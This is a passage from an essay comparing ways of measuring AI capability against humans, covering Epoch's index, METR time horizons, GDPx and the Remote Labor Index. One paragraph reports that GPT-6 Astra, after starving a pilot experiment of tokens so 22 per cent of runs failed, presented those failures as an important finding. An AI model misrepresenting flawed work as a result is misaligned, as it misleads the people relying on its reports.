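The weak point is the assumption that the number of erased bits limits intelligence. Perrier reasons that a planner compares possible futures, discards most of them and overwrites its memory. But a reversible computer could in principle make the same comparison while erasing almost nothing. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies. Nobody has measured α, so the formula doesn't yet give a number for any real system.

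A simpler problem with using this measure to compare people and machines is that it can favour a device with very limited abilities. Suppose a person scores 0.8 on 20 watts, or 25 watts per unit of score. A data-centre AI scores 0.9 on 20 kilowatts, or about 22,000 watts per unit. A pocket calculator scores only 0.05, all of it in arithmetic, but runs on a thousandth of a watt, or 0.02 watts per unit. By this measure, the calculator is 1,250 times better than the person and about a million times better than the AI. That comparison may be useful for estimating power needs, but it doesn't show which is smarter in the usual sense of the word.

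### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a more practical approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. Few models have taken all of them, but if models A and B took one test and models B and C took another, the index uses B to compare A with C. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. A computer calculates the capability and difficulty scores together.

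*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a formula much like Rasch's:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 would score 12 per cent, one at 150 would score 50, one at 160 would score 88 and one at 170 would score 98.

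This lets us compare models released years apart, even when the older tests are too easy to distinguish the newer ones. But the index is an interval scale. If we added 1,000 to every C and every D, all the expected scores would stay the same, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Epoch AI itself describes an index value on its own as an abstract number. We also can't convert a difference in index values into a single odds ratio, because steepness varies between benchmarks. A ten-point difference multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 on the benchmark above, but by only 2.7 on one half as steep.

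The index also becomes less certain at the top, because once a system gets nearly everything right, a large increase in capability hardly changes its score. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using a simplified version of the model. One benchmark score puts a system at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95 per cent on the same benchmark would put it at 176, give or take 4.

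Averages can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164.

### Two models that tie on the index

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of its index. But when staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65 per cent (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models fully met the standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

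*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the method and reports an October round with slightly older models. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. A model's score is the share of items it satisfies on the checklist Epoch AI would use for an employee, and only a score of 100 per cent means the model could take over the task.

A score of 65 per cent is therefore still a failure and doesn't mean that a model is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such an experiment would satisfy many items on the checklist and still be useless.

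The 17-point difference may be partly chance, because hand-grading limits how many tasks Epoch AI can include. In October, the two leading models had both averaged 65 per cent. But we would expect such a result from an index built on benchmarks. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. The models did worst on open-ended work, such as picking up Epoch AI's graphic style from examples.

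Epoch AI also dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing such tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what is left to automate, but it means the average can stay the same, or even fall, while models take over more of the work.

Other tests rank the same two models differently. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis run GDPx, a test with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, and left out government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes scores of 37.6 per cent for Astra and 9.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in one of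 the fields, AI alignment. If all 11 fields count equally, that field alone adds 2.6 points to Astra's lead. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as some other tests do. They may be right for tracking the best models, but an employer in real estate would reasonably want a different list.

### Hours of human work

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks that it completes half the time, where length means how long they take a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths:

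chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. Horizons for 80 per cent success are shorter.

Time has a true zero, so we can say that a model with a horizon of ten hours can handle tasks ten times as long as a model with a horizon of one hour. But the first model may be only slightly more reliable at each step. Suppose a task consists of steps that take a person a minute each, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right will complete 69 steps in a row half the time, so its horizon is a little over an hour. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent, an improvement of less than one percentage point, makes the horizon ten times as long, at 693 steps or about 11.5 hours.

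The horizon also depends on the tasks. A person doing one long multiplication a minute would need a working year to do 120,000 of them, while a chip can do them all in less than a millionth of a second. For decades, computers have had horizons of many years on arithmetic alone. The horizon also depends on whose time we count, because somebody who knows a program well can fix it much faster than a newcomer.

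Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, where models succeeded on much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. From June to October 2026, the horizon for 80 per cent success inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly than forecast. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, and staff may keep the long or difficult parts of a job for themselves. But he and METR agree that one likely reason for the gap is that benchmark tasks can be graded automatically, while real work is messier.

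### Money

We could use existing prices to weight different tasks, multiplying the amount of work a machine does on each task by the price of that work and adding up the results. Prices reflect what people want, and a dollar of legal advice counts the same as a dollar of design.

The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring overall superiority. It consists of 240 freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, such as logos, architectural drawings and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5 per cent when the test came out in October 2025 and 15.8 per cent in July 2026. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's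 *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026).

The score rose more than 16-fold in about a year, while the failure rate fell from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent, an improvement of only 1.7 times. The score can rise by at most another factor of 2.4, to 100 per cent. At that point the AI would match or beat the professionals on every project, but the index couldn't show by how much.

The projects were worth just over $140,000 in total, with an average price of about $580 and a median of $200. A few expensive projects therefore make up much of the value, so a model that completed 41 per cent of the projects could have done much more or less than 41 per cent of the work by value. The test also leaves out physical work, talking to clients and jobs that last for months.

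A more serious problem with using prices to measure ability is that they fall when machines make a task cheap, so a task counts for less the more completely machines surpass people at it. A person who earns $20 an hour and takes a minute to do a long multiplication is paid about 33 cents for it. A trillion multiplications would be worth about $330 billion at that rate, but they are worth almost nothing at today's prices, because a chip can do them with about 10 joules of energy, which costs less than a millionth of a dollar.

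### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some writers think it is a mistake to look for one number that measures overall superiority. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He gave the example of squirrels, which can remember where they buried thousands of acorns. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become just like us before it surpasses us may miss what is happening.

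*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) develops Schneider's view and defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list and weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different result. People seem generally intelligent partly because we judge ourselves on tasks that suit us, rather than on ones we can't do, such as sensing electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

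An IQ test score is weak evidence of a machine's overall ability. People who do well on the test's puzzles may tend to do well at other things, but this pattern need not hold for machines. Language models can score above the human average and still lack abilities that nearly every person with the same score has. Failure at one task is equally weak evidence that a machine lacks ability overall. An image-recognition program that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle may still be very capable, much as people are capable despite falling for optical illusions.

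The three-task example supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about the weights, since equally reasonable choices gave results from 3 to 3 × 10^11. But a measure can be useful without being uniquely correct. Inflation figures combine the prices of bread, rent and haircuts, weighted by what households buy. Different weights would give somewhat different rates, but hardly anyone concludes that prices can't rise overall. Inflation is easier to measure than overall superiority, though, because most prices change by similar amounts, while the ratio of machine to human performance ranges from below 1 to 10^14 depending on the task.

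A single number can summarize much of the difference between AI models. The curves behind the Epoch Capabilities Index fit most of the results fairly well, which would be impossible if a model's scores on different tests were unrelated. The scores may be related partly because developers build their models in similar ways and train them on similar text. People differ from models much more than models differ from each other, so a scale that works for comparing two models may not work for comparing a model with a person.

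### Large inputs and small steps

Others accept a single scale but expect machines to move along it slowly. They argue that ability grows with the logarithm of the computing that goes into a model, so each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same number of points. Ten thousand times as much computing would then add only four such steps. The index fits this pattern, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capabilities have risen roughly in a straight line over time, while the computing used to train leading models has multiplied every year. The method doesn't use dates or amounts of computing, so the straight line isn't built into it directly.

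The straight line is partly a result of the scale. The index is a kind of logarithm of the odds of success. If Epoch AI published 10^(C/20) instead of C, every ranking and expected score would stay the same, but the line would become an exponential curve, rising tenfold for every 20 points of C. Neither version is the true amount of intelligence. The benchmarks also affect the shape, because developers keep writing new ones that are just hard enough for the latest models.

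Four steps may also be a large advance. Suppose that in some game each tenfold increase in computing adds 200 Elo points. Four such steps, or 10,000 times the computing, add 800 points, and the improved program would score about 99% against its old version. We could describe this as 800 more points or as odds 100 times better. The argument does show that 10,000 times the hardware doesn't give 10,000 times the ability, so it is a mistake to multiply intelligence by the number of chips.

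### Being better at nearly everything

We can say that one system is ahead of another on every task without using a single scale. If all of a machine's gains are above 1, so is every mean of them, whatever the weights. In the three-task example, the size of the machine's lead depends on which mean is used, but the machine is ahead on all of them. The choice of mean can change who is ahead only if the person is better at some task. If the third gain were 0.2 instead of 1.1, the arithmetic mean would still be about 3 × 10^11 and the geometric mean would be about 13,000, but the harmonic mean would be 0.6, which means the person would finish first on a job that needed all three tasks equally.

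Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. To check this, we need a list of domains and a comparison in each, but we don't need to weigh the domains against each other. The many dimensions of intelligence therefore don't rule out superintelligence, as *If Anyone Builds It* also argues.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a machine will ever get so far ahead on such a broad range of tasks. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. This prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. A machine that works differently could be worse than people at some things or better at all of them. The evidence so far supports their prediction. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor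 Ethan Mollick concluded that Fable 5.2 was close to being as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Machines can overtake people at more and more tasks without becoming a definite number of times smarter. The difference in ability may start to matter while people are still better at some tasks. What happens to chimpanzees now depends mostly on people, even though chimpanzees climb better and, in a 2007 experiment, young chimpanzees beat university students at remembering where numbers had flashed up on a screen.
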